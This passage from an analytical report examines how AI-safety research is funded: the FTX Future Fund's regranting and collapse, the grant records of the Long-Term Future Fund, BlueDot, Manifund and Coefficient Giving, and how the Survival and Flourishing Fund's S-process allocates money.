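Three weeks was also a short time for outsiders to hear about the open call, think of a project and apply, especially if they had full-time jobs. One reader with links to effective altruism and cryptocurrency didn't discover the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The lack of outside founders is a reason to doubt very short open calls, but it is weak evidence about longer ones.

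The fund partly randomised who got a regranting budget and who could only recommend grants, but it did not randomise which channel a project went through. Beckstead said the randomisation was meant to make the selection fairer and less of a judgement on the people involved. Comparing the two groups could have shown how much it matters whether someone can decide on a grant or only suggest one, but the fund never published a comparison. The channels also overlapped, since Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, got money through both regranting and the open call.

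Parker Whitfill, commenting on the update, suggested that the fund approve some grants at random, or compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

The fund's early preference has had a lasting influence all the same, and Manifund cites it in support of its own regranting.

### The collapse

The fund planned to review regranting more systematically once the trial ended in the autumn, but the review never appeared. By 1 September the fund had awarded $160m, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's team resigned as the company collapsed, writing in a letter quoted by Fortune (2022) that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

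Some people had already made plans that depended on money they never received. Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge on the promise of $158,000, as Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*. The fund had not yet paid him, he couldn't find replacement funding, and he left in February 2023. Guaranteed funding can encourage exploration only if the funder can keep its promise. Having more than 100 regrantors did not protect grantees, because all the regrantors depended on the same donor.

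Grantees who had already received their money risked losing it, because American bankruptcy law can require recipients to return payments made within 90 days before a filing. Some tried to give money back before anyone demanded it. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2m had contacted him. The risk lasted two years, until the main deadline for claims passed in November 2024, according to the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, although a commenter warned that grantees outside the United States might face longer limits. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced in *EV updates* that it had reached settlements with the FTX estate.

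Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees working in its areas to apply for replacement funding. It gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise, and a total of $753,162 to help individuals change career plans. It also paused most of its other grants aimed at the long-term future, so the collapse delayed decisions even for people who had never applied to the Future Fund.

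FTX's collapse makes it harder to use later results to compare the three channels. It would have affected a regrantee who had already spent a summer stipend very differently from a professor still waiting for a multi-year grant, even if the channel made no difference to their work. A fair follow-up would need to record how much of each grant arrived and when, and whether another funder replaced the rest.

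## Disclosed records of micro-grants and regrants

The Future Fund made its small grants in a single year. The Long-Term Future Fund, BlueDot, grantmaking.ai and Manifund have published enough to show what small grants usually pay for.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). For years it was the obvious place for someone without an institution to ask for a few months' pay. It took applications year-round, and most of its managers were part-timers who also did related work.

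| Period | Grants | Paid out | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to April 2021 | 27 | $1.65m | $61,000 | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16m | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36m | $38,000 | $30,000 |
| 2025 | 20 | $1.16m | $58,000 | – |
| First half of 2026 | 13 | $0.69m | $53,000 | – |

The first row comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). The next two come from the fund's later payout reports, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The last two come from Manifund's bulletin, which also reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024. The medians for the two later payout reports cover only the grants that the fund listed publicly, 261 and 128 respectively. About three-quarters of the grants in each set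 were micro-grants.

The following split groups the listed grants by their descriptions. A grant counts as training if its description mentions study, a degree, new skills or a career change, even if it also mentions research. Field-building includes explaining AI risk to the public, and "other" is mostly biosecurity, forecasting and general research on the long-term future.

| Purpose | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
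|---|---|---|
| AI research, mostly independent | 98 (38%) | 69 (54%) |
| Training and career transitions | 73 (28%) | 25 (20%) |
| Field-building | 44 (17%) | 15 (12%) |
| Other | 46 (18%) | 19 (15%) |

Many grants paid for both learning and research, so another reader could easily sort several of them differently between the first two rows. Applicants wrote most of the descriptions, and those asking for money to study had a reason to mention a research project.

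The shift from training to research is large enough to hold despite these problems, and it fits the fund's stated plans. In a late-2024 appeal for donations, the Long-Term Future Fund said that BlueDot's courses and the MATS programme had taken over much of the work of preparing beginners. It expected to make fewer grants to people starting out and more to those with some training. More than two-thirds of the participants in a MATS cohort usually applied to the fund. Small grants therefore often went to people whose careers had begun with training funded by a larger institutional grant.

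In the later period, field-building made up 12% of the listed grants but about a fifth of the money, partly because $272,800 went to Apart Research, which runs short research contests and fellowships.

### Six months at a time

Of the 128 grants listed for 2023–24, about 84 had a stated duration. Roughly 80% of these ran for six months or less, and none ran for more than a year. The fund often renewed them. Zhang and colleagues describe the researcher Logan Smith, who had received $40,000 every six months for two years.

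Two years of six-month grants require one initial decision and three renewals. If each renewal had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), a new grantee would have a 51% chance of being funded for the full two years. Manso's model suggests that such a grantee should favour projects that produce something to show within a few months.

The pay only partly reflected this insecurity. Managers commonly offered about 70% of what they thought someone would earn in industry. According to Bergal and colleagues, grantees got no health insurance or office, and had less financial security than employees. One manager, Oliver Habryka, thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more to cover such costs. In its 2024 appeal, the fund admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience.

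Grantees also depended on the Long-Term Future Fund's fundraising. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money became scarcer after FTX collapsed. By July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending. It raised its standard to a level that would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants, and put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that still passed. Some affected applicants didn't know this. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report, one applicant described emailing twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised.

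If a funding shortage means that good results can't protect a researcher from losing support, the researcher has less reason to choose safe research than under a strict renewal rule, but more reason to look for a job. Grant records don't show whether a researcher left because a project failed or because the fund ran short.

### Why the fund closed

Lack of money probably doesn't explain the drop to 20 grants in 2025. When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7m, enough for three years of spending at the 2025 rate.

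In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, its head, Caleb Parikh, gave several other reasons for closing. He and his colleagues had work they thought more valuable than reviewing small grants, including setting up other funds. Other grantmakers had also started handling large numbers of applications, which was rare in 2017. A fund that relies on its managers' spare time is vulnerable to both changes.

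Parikh also wrote that many of the grants he was most enthusiastic about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA, which was responsible for the grants. Over time, he wrote, he was "shaping what [he] was willing to consider" around what CEA could easily handle.

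This suggests that the organization that legally houses a funder can make it more cautious, even if the funder's managers want to take risks. But this evidence is one person's account, and he didn't say how many grants he had passed over. He also thought CEA's caution was reasonable, and said that most of the fund's grants had caused no difficulty. Refused or discouraged applications would be the best evidence, but the database doesn't include them.

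Similar restrictions affect other small grants. BlueDot can't send money to people in some countries, including China and India. Many wealthy donors give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that mostly pay established charities. An independent researcher usually needs a charity to receive money from one of these funds on their behalf. Manifund offers to handle this paperwork, as well as loans and investments for companies, and considers this service a main reason for donors to use its platform. Without it, a donor hoping to support unusual individuals might well fund an organisation instead.

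The fund set aside roughly $2.8m of its remaining money for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which can pay individuals and companies. About $0.9m went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

EA Funds, a part of CEA, runs the new fund. It has appointed Lowe Lundin as the fund's full-time head and planned to hire a second grantmaker. The fund concentrates on technical AI safety and governance, and has dropped biosecurity and nuclear risk except where they involve AI. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, with few above $300,000. EA Funds argues that new organisations are now scarcer than money, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. It expects most grants to achieve little, but a few to achieve enough to justify the others.

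The new fund can't yet provide evidence for this because its public record contained no grants as of 1 November 2026. It had promised a first quarterly report by the end of the year. It aims to answer applicants within six to eight weeks but was warning them of longer waits. Its grants to individuals and companies still go through CEA, which is trying to reduce the legal friction Parikh described.

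### BlueDot and grantmaking.ai

BlueDot has taken over much of this market. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m, according to Manifund, almost all of them that year. The overall mean of about $7,200 combines two very different programmes:

| BlueDot programme | Grants | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid grants | 1,181 | $3.50m | $3,000 |
| Career transition grants | 95 | $5.65m | $59,500 |

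Rapid grants made up 93% of BlueDot's grants, but 62% of the money went to career transition grants, which pay people to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. Most of this money therefore went to field-building. BlueDot's role grew in September 2026, when it took over Coefficient Giving's career transition programme. BlueDot also makes "seed grants" of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects and organisations but publishes no total for them, so these figures probably understate its support for new ventures.

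BlueDot's rapid grants can pay for time to explore, which should suit uncertain work. But grantees need written approval before changing their plans substantially, and must report within 60 days of finishing. These requirements hardly matter for a three-week experiment, though needing approval could discourage people doing open-ended research from changing course, unless BlueDot approves changes as quickly as it approves grants.

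BlueDot's public list is too incomplete to show how much of this money went to research, events or travel. In early November it contained 851 rapid grants worth $2.09m. The 330 missing grants averaged about $4,300, compared with $2,500 for those listed, so the list understates the average size of a rapid grant.

The much smaller grantmaking.ai, which operates under Manifund, ran one round in 2026 with $1m from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes grants of this size as hard for large institutions to evaluate cheaply. The round received 581 applications and funded 33 (5.7%), with an average grant of $30,303.

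Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and 143 failed an initial screening. Supporting all 91 at the average amount would have cost about $2.8m. The programme was designed for projects that big funders miss, but it had to turn down most of those its reviewers endorsed. Its retrospective, published on 14 August, included many ideas for the future, with the caveat that plans would take time. By November the programme had announced no second round. Some applicants may get another chance, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai.

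The three reviewers, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, are also Manifund regrantors. An applicant whose project didn't appeal to them would therefore face some of the same people at Manifund. This means applicants can get fewer independent opinions than there are programmes offering small grants.

### What Manifund's regrantors chose

Manifund looks for regrantors who have good judgement, useful contacts and at least five hours a month to spare. It tries to cover different countries, subjects and employers, and mostly avoids people who can already direct philanthropic money. Many of the regrantors it chose for 2025 had received Manifund grants themselves.

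Manifund (2025) told regrantors that good regrants are often local, small and fast. A local grant goes to someone in the regrantor's own network whom the big funders don't know about. "Small" excludes most organisations that have already raised $1m, since these should be able to approach larger funders.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists all 146 regrants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2m, which Manifund also describes as its 2025 giving. The table classifies them by project title and, where available, the regrantor's explanation. A recipient counts as an organisation if the grant went to a named group or its continuing programme. Amounts are approximate because Manifund rounds them.

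| | April–December 2025 | | January–June 2026 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Grants | Money | Grants | Money |
| **All regrants** | 99 | $1,140,000 | 47 | $843,000 |
| **Size** | | | | |
| Under $10,000 | 54 | $165,000 | 28 | $92,000 |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | 41 | $680,000 | 13 | $201,000 |
| $50,000 or more | 4 | $295,000 | 6 | $550,000 |
| **Purpose** | | | | |
| AI research | 42 | $421,000 | 26 | $668,000 |
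| Communication about AI | 21 | $309,000 | 5 | $35,000 |
| Field-building | 17 | $319,000 | 5 | $67,000 |
| Travel and careers | 5 | $35,000 | 5 | $46,000 |
| Not about AI | 14 | $56,000 | 6 | $28,000 |
| **Recipient** | | | | |
| Organisation | 34 | $509,000 | 21 | $660,000 |
| Individual or small project | 65 | $631,000 | 26 | $183,000 |

The median regrant was $7,000 in 2025 and $5,000 in 2026. But the ten largest accounted for 43% of the money, and organisations' share rose from 45% to 78%. Much of that rise came from five regrantors who gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

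Several regrantors often backed the same project, and eight projects received 56% of all the money. Some of these grants don't fit Manifund's description of a good regrant. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, had wanted to fund individuals studying deceptive AI, but he gave $25,000, about half his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which he acknowledged wasn't the kind of thing he had planned to support. Two other regrantors argued that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders, which is a reasonable basis for an exception to a rule about size.

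Manifund considers it an advantage that regrantors can follow one another's recommendations, and this does help a promising project raise a useful amount quickly. But the theoretical case for regranting depends on one enthusiast seeing what others can't. If the second and third regrantors mostly trust the first, their money adds little independent evidence that the project is good, although a later funder might mistake it for agreement among experts.

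### Friends, colleagues and mentees

Regrantors are supposed to use their networks, so some of their grants go to people they know. Manifund said it would rather see Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, fund the people he mentored at MATS than fund MATS itself. Its records include $19,000 from Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, for a project apparently from his own MATS mentoring group. Kidd, who heads MATS, made 38 of the 146 regrants.

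There are good reasons for this, since a mentor has already done most of the evaluation and a large foundation is unlikely to know people that junior. But a mentor may benefit from a mentee's success, and someone equally talented with no connection to a regrantor will probably never be considered. People deciding alone may also favour those who resemble them, as in the study of start-up judges.

Manifund's main safeguard against conflicts of interest is disclosure, and some regrantors declare connections in their public explanations. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, for instance, she noted that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Readers can discount a recommendation for a conflict only if they know about it, and many of the smaller regrants have little or no explanation.

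Publicity also affects who applies. The Long-Term Future Fund pointed out in its appeal that people who need privacy, or whose case depends on confidential information, can't easily use a platform where everything is public. The fund offered confidentiality, which made its own public record less complete. In 2022–23, 52 of its grantees, who received $1.41m, asked it not to report their grants. Another 13, who received about $530,000, asked the same in the following period. Some of this work was sensitive. Zhang and colleagues describe an anonymous $17,000 grant for research on weaknesses in the security of biotechnology, which Linch Zhang thought might be the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year. He also suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because public funding can be annoying.

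Many of the regrantors Manifund considers its best have been AI company employees, and some have become rich enough to make large donations. Manifund (2026) therefore wants them to fund part of their own regranting budgets in 2026, an idea it has tried with a micro-grant programme run by Leo Gao. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give that year can also join as a fully self-funded regrantor.

With $2m, Manifund could run a programme like its last one. With $5m, it would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and give another 20 people $50,000 each. Manifund (2026) lists people it would like to recruit, not all of whom had agreed to take part. Six are listed as AI company employees, five at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

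Employees know which research their companies need and who is good at it. They would be spending their own money rather than their company's, but the plan could still make outside research more like research inside the companies. The Long-Term Future Fund had presented itself as a partial counterweight to AI companies, partly because people hoping to work at one may be reluctant to criticise it. A grant from one of the company's employees could create the same reluctance. Manifund also proposes regrantors from policy and advocacy groups, including an organiser of protests against AI development, who would help balance the programme if they received similar amounts.

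### Small grants and risk

Small grants for a course fee or a two-month research trial test whether a person suits the field, but seldom test a new idea. When the Long-Term Future Fund paid Bart Bussmann $9,057 for a two-month trial in 2023, the uncertainty was mostly about the recipient. Small grants look very risky by the usual proxy, because so many go to first-time recipients, but their purposes suggest less risk. A funder that wanted unorthodox theories of alignment would need to count such grants separately.

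About a third of the 69 research grants in the fund's 2023–24 list were for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The area was popular, and one person could get results on a small model within months. This fits the theory that short grant terms encourage quick, visible results, but it could equally be because MATS trained many people in interpretability who then applied. The fund then raised its standard for such projects, reasoning that other funders and employers now supported them.

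Other small grants keep existing work going. Manifund's regrantors gave bridge funding of $150,000 to Lyptus Research and $18,000 to TransformerLens, a software library. They gave $115,000 to Apart Research when its money was about to run out. The three together received 14% of all the money in the table. Bridge funding may protect a risky project, and a fast funder is particularly well placed to provide it, but it extends work that somebody has already chosen.

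Defenders of small grants can point to projects that a conventional panel would probably have rejected. Three regrantors gave $80,000 to research on how AI systems might reason about other agents they can't communicate with. Another $40,000 went to a project on building models of the world that are separate from an AI's goals. Thomas Larsen, who supported both, said he had checked the first with several people he trusted, so even this unusual choice drew on a network. The Long-Term Future Fund tended to approve a grant if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral. It voted to approve $99,330 for a group maintaining AI safety websites, although two managers who examined the proposal were unconvinced. The rule allowed disagreement, but in that case it led the fund to support infrastructure rather than daring research.

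Some of the fund's mid-sized grants were bold bets on research. Habryka recommended $100,000 towards two years of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment, although he had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He also backed a $220,000 grant for a year of Alexander Turner's research, even though he disagreed with its direction. Turner had already produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed he was partly wrong.

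Turner's history suggests a better case for micro-grants. The fund gave him about $30,000 in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022 before offering the larger sum. Staged funding is supposed to work this way, and in this case the same fund paid for the next stage. BlueDot limits its rapid grants to $20,000, so it must often leave the next stage to a different programme or funder.

Manifund also argues that most people know of a few good opportunities, so the first $100,000 from a newcomer may do more good than the last $100,000 from a professional. That could be true even if regrantors mostly fund friends and ordinary projects. The argument supports spreading decisions among more people, but it doesn't show that those people take more risks.

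Public records generally omit the proposals that funders rejected, so they can't show how grants affect which work people attempt. The exception is grantmaking.ai, which said it would publish every application, review and decision. If its 33 winners were all among the 91 applications that reviewers endorsed, then another 58 were endorsed but not funded. Following both groups for a year or two would show whether a grant of about $30,000 led people to attempt work they would otherwise have dropped.

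## Disclosed records of large grants and pooled rounds

BlueDot's grants total about as much as Coefficient Giving commits to AI safety every three or four days. Large grants and pooled rounds determine what most of the money funds, although small grants reach more people.

### Coefficient Giving's largest grants

Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m. Of all the grants above $20m it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, more than half came in 2026. In September it named four of that year's AI grants:

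| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | New organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | Theoretical and automated alignment research | Yes |
| Redwood Research | Over $70m for two years | Research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | No |
| Epoch AI | $68m for three years | Data, benchmarks and the economics of AI | No |
| Institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10m to start | Bringing top mathematicians into AI safety | Yes |

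Resolution is the clearest example of a grant making possible work that no collection of micro-grants could support. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at AISI, leads it with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that received $276,000 from SFF in 2025. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and enough computing power to work on closer to equal terms with the AI companies. They also plan to automate much of their research and expect theory to help, because a proof is a much better filter for machine-generated ideas than an experiment.

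Even this grant has stages. Resolution gets $108m outright, while the other $52m depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Neither condition requires early results, so by Manso's argument the grant shouldn't push the researchers towards safe projects, though it does give Resolution a reason to grow.

Coefficient Giving also asks existing grantees to propose bigger plans, including more computing and higher salaries. Epoch AI's new grant is about $23m a year, up from less than $8.5m a year over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. This is some of the better evidence in the field for a treatment effect, since a funder's encouragement led the same organisation to attempt more. But the evidence comes from the funder, and the larger plan isn't necessarily bolder, because much of Epoch's growth is in benchmarking and data, which it already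 did.

By the usual proxy for risk, 55% of the money in the table went to risky grants, because Resolution and Tsimerman's institute are new. But Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so their ability is already clear. These grants are bets on their plans, whereas a micro-grant for a career change is mostly a bet on the person.

Four grants that a funder chose to publicise are a poor sample of its portfolio, and the public database isn't much better. According to Manifund, the database omits the grants to Redwood, Tsimerman and Resolution. Together these are worth over $240m, about as much as everything the database lists for the main AI fund in 2026. Anyone who classified the 2026 database by purpose would therefore miss at least $230m of technical research and could easily conclude that Coefficient Giving had moved away from funding it.

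The database shows that smaller field-building grants continued in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a copy of one entry, records about $1.04m for a programme that trains engineers for alignment work. Two other copied entries are its *Apart Research*, which records $161,280 for monthly research contests, and its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, which records $140,000 for a three-day conference. The same funder had supported the first two recipients before.

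Large grants can now be made quickly. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, which is close to the champion rule venture capital firms use for early investments. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's $10m grant 12 days after first speaking to him, about as long as BlueDot takes to decide on a career transition grant.

### Staff time and the search for founders

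Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior grantmakers, wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in their first year, and quite possibly more than $100m. He argued that if the organisation hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

He described three kinds of grantmaking: answering applications, renewing and expanding existing grants, and creating new organisations. To create an organisation, staff look for a gap in the field, outline a project to fill it and recruit a founder. This takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two kinds. As its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, Coefficient Giving still shifted towards creating organisations, because important gaps had not attracted good applications. It closed one of its open calls to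 free up staff time, although Muehlhauser would have preferred to do both.

Researchers answering an open call propose work that the funder may never have considered. If the funder closes the call and has staff recruit founders instead, its own strategy largely determines the work. Muehlhauser's examples included a scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors and better technology for monitoring models' written reasoning. These projects are ambitious and possibly urgent, but a grantmaker can specify them in advance, which is much harder to do for a new theory of alignment.

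In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invited would-be founders to come forward. Outsiders can again bring proposals, although the project also publishes a list of initiatives Coefficient Giving wants. Manifund lists three funding tiers: $200,000 to $2m for "pre-seed" projects, $2m to $20m for "seed" projects, and $20m to $200m or more for projects ready to scale. The lowest tier starts at ten times BlueDot's limit for a rapid grant. There is no deadline, and Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that seem to be AI-generated or unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

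The writer Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF evaluator, disputed that grantmakers were the bottleneck. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10m well. SFF hires people for a month or two and moves millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

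Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving. Its next project may be worthwhile but less valuable than other uses of the same money. It may have found a use for more money only after its last grant, or be waiting for staff to investigate a renewal. He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas his new hires would spend much of their time on strategy and recruiting founders.

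Alexander and Muehlhauser were partly talking about different grants. Finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet takes months of skilled work, and Alexander's examples don't show otherwise. But Muehlhauser concedes in two of his reasons that staff shortages also delay money for organisations that Coefficient Giving already trusts. A simple rule for topping up grants to those organisations would help, though it could also expand groups that have stopped doing well.

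### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides these decisions among outsiders. Someone usually has to back an application with a speculation grant before SFF's evaluators consider it. According to SFF, only applicants who get one no later than two weeks after the deadline are guaranteed a place in the round. Evaluators can add other applications but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Independent researchers also need a charity to receive the money for them.

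The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, then proceed as follows:

1. They skim the applications, declare conflicts of interest and choose which ones to investigate.
2. For each application, they enter the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing. They can also change how quickly the value falls between those points.
3. They read one another's notes, discuss the applications and revise their numbers.
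4. The funders read the notes and enter similar numbers for the evaluators, showing how much they value letting each one direct more money.
5. Software hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the evaluator whom the funder currently values most, and from there to the application that this evaluator currently values most.
6. The funders make final adjustments.

Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar for project X at 10 and the first dollar for project Y at 5, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero once a project has received $200,000. The evaluator's first $100,000 all goes to X, at which point another dollar for X is also worth 5. After that, both projects receive money. If the evaluator directs $250,000 in total, X gets $150,000 and Y gets $100,000, and another dollar for either is worth 2.5.

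An evaluator who considers a project worthless can't stop another evaluator from funding it, and spends their own share on something else. This is deliberate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes the process as favouring projects that excite at least one evaluator, rather than projects that excite everyone.

Speculation grants use individual judgement too, but they also reward agreement with the evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives the rule for updating the budget of the person who made the grant:

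new budget = old budget − grant + (V × M)

V is the evaluators' valuation of the grant, on a scale where the best dollar in the round is worth $1. M is a multiplier that depends on how much the funder wants to spend on replenishing budgets. In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and makes a $50,000 grant, which the evaluators value at $33,000. If M is 3, her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If the evaluators valued the grant at $0, her new budget would be $150,000.

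Alice can still back something the evaluators won't like, but she will have less to give next time. Someone who wants to keep their influence therefore has a reason to predict what the evaluators will value. The Future Fund's bonuses for regrantors created a similar incentive. If Alice is also an evaluator, SFF excludes her own scores. This matters because five of the nine evaluators SFF named in 2025 were also on its public list of speculators.

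### What SFF funded in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants worth $34.33m, of which roughly $29m went to work on AI. The median grant was about $240,000. Only five were micro-grants. The 25 large grants made up two-thirds of the money.

Of the 88 recipients, 82 had received a speculation grant, with a median of $40,000. These grants often served mainly to get a proposal into the round. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, got $20,000 from a speculator and a total recommendation of $1.01m. Evaluators considered about 120 proposals that year, so a proposal that reached them had a good chance of funding. The hardest step may therefore be finding one enthusiastic speculator, but SFF's announcement doesn't include the number of applicants who failed to find one.

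SFF splits its evaluators into three tracks. Six people work on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, which is about avoiding concentrations of power, and three on the Fairness Track, which is about helping disadvantaged people. In 46 of the 88 grants, a single track supplied at least 90% of the money. For example, the Freedom Track supplied 97% of the $1.6m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI. This pattern fits SFF's aim of funding what a few people are excited about. But it probably overstates how much the evaluators disagree, because once one track has funded a project well, the others have less reason to add to it.

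SFF allocates part of the money by averaging all the evaluators' numbers to create an artificial evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender". SFF allocated $3.6m this way in 2025, 42% of it to three organisations: FAR AI (which does technical research), the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a centre for journalism about AI.

SFF labels almost every grant "general support", so the table below classifies the large grants by what each recipient mainly did.

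| Main activity | Large grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, advocacy and public communication | 12 | $10.3m |
| Technical AI research and testing | 5 | $3.9m |
| Biosecurity and biotechnology | 3 | $2.9m |
| Forecasting | 2 | $2.8m |
| Field-building | 2 | $2.3m |
| Other | 1 | $0.6m |

SFF's large grants therefore went more to influencing policy and public opinion than to alignment research. Its mid-sized grants were more unusual. Six went to small groups or individuals working on mathematical theories of agents and alignment, including $258,000 for John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor. The Eisenstat Research Program received a large grant of $593,000 for the same kind of work, bringing the total for the seven grants to about $1.7m. Universities received three grants totalling $582,000.

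This is a better record of supporting independent theory than most of the micro-grant programmes have, and the grants were big enough to pay for a year or more of work. This suggests that letting individuals champion projects matters more for unorthodox research than keeping grants small.

### The 2026 round

SFF's main 2026 round recommended $63.13m across 115 grants, according to Manifund. The mean grant rose from $390,000 to $549,000. SFF had estimated a total of $14m to $28m, and the split between tracks differed even more from its estimates.

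| | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6m–$12m | $15.0m | $10m–$20m | $13.5m |
| Freedom Track | $2m–$4m | $14.0m | $2m–$4m | $31.2m |
| Fairness Track | $2m–$4m | $1.8m | $2m–$4m | $8.0m |
| Synthetic Mean | – | $3.6m | – | $10.4m |

The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed half the money in 2026, an average of about $10m each, compared with about $2m each for the Main Track's six. That money did not necessarily all go to work on freedom, because evaluators can fund any eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track directed $14m, although applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.1m. The funders apparently liked those evaluators' judgement. An applicant who used the published estimates to decide whether to apply, or which track to choose, would have been badly misled.

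The round also caused disputes. Ethan Ashkie, who heads Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, admitted in September that it had created confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC did not forward some of the evaluators' grant recommendations. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October SFF withdrew a recommendation for Wentworth because it objected to public statements he had made, though he had already received a speculation grant.

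SFC also asked nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposals that might do harm as well as good. This is close to a veto for possible harm, except that the opinions are non-binding and the funders make the final decision. The review mostly concerns advocacy, so it may have little effect on technical research. Still, grantees who see a recommendation withdrawn over public statements may become more careful about what they say.

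An evaluator from the 2026 round criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*, and another evaluator from the round endorsed the criticism. SFF had estimated 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The critic read no applications in full, found that some evaluators' numbers didn't match their views, and complained that nobody follows an applicant from one year to the next. Applicants wait five months for a decision. Even so, the critic thought the grants were probably more than half as valuable as those a better system would have made with the same budget.

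A member of the SFC team replied that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals, and that speculators had approved more than $8m in April and May for people who couldn't wait. SFC has kept the form long partly because a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, as Adda and Ottaviani's model predicts. But evaluators who can give most proposals only a few seconds will probably favour names they recognise. If so, the S-process is worse at finding newcomers than its design suggests, and depends heavily on speculators to find them.

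### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's speculation grants, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Like SFF, it uses a version of the S-process, but it aims to make applying and evaluating quicker and plans to hold a round every month. "Direct grantors" can give money immediately, and the next round repays their budgets from the first money it allocates to the same project. By contrast, SFF may give a speculator more or less than the original grant.

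Lightcone Commons charges up to 5%, including 2% for the evaluators. On the $45m expected in the first round, the evaluators' share would be as much as $900,000, or $60,000 each if all 15 split it equally. Paying evaluators properly could give them time to read the applications, but it doesn't necessarily bring in new people. Five of the 15 are on SFF's public list of speculators, and the first round's donors include both of SFF's main funders.

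The platform had published no overall results by 1 November, about a week after its recommendations were due. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small programme that is moving onto the platform, had already completed a round by email. The fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction, and it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. These micro-grants averaged $16,500 and covered a narrow, fairly theoretical subject, so a pooled platform can in principle support small grants as well as large ones.

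### Government and academic money

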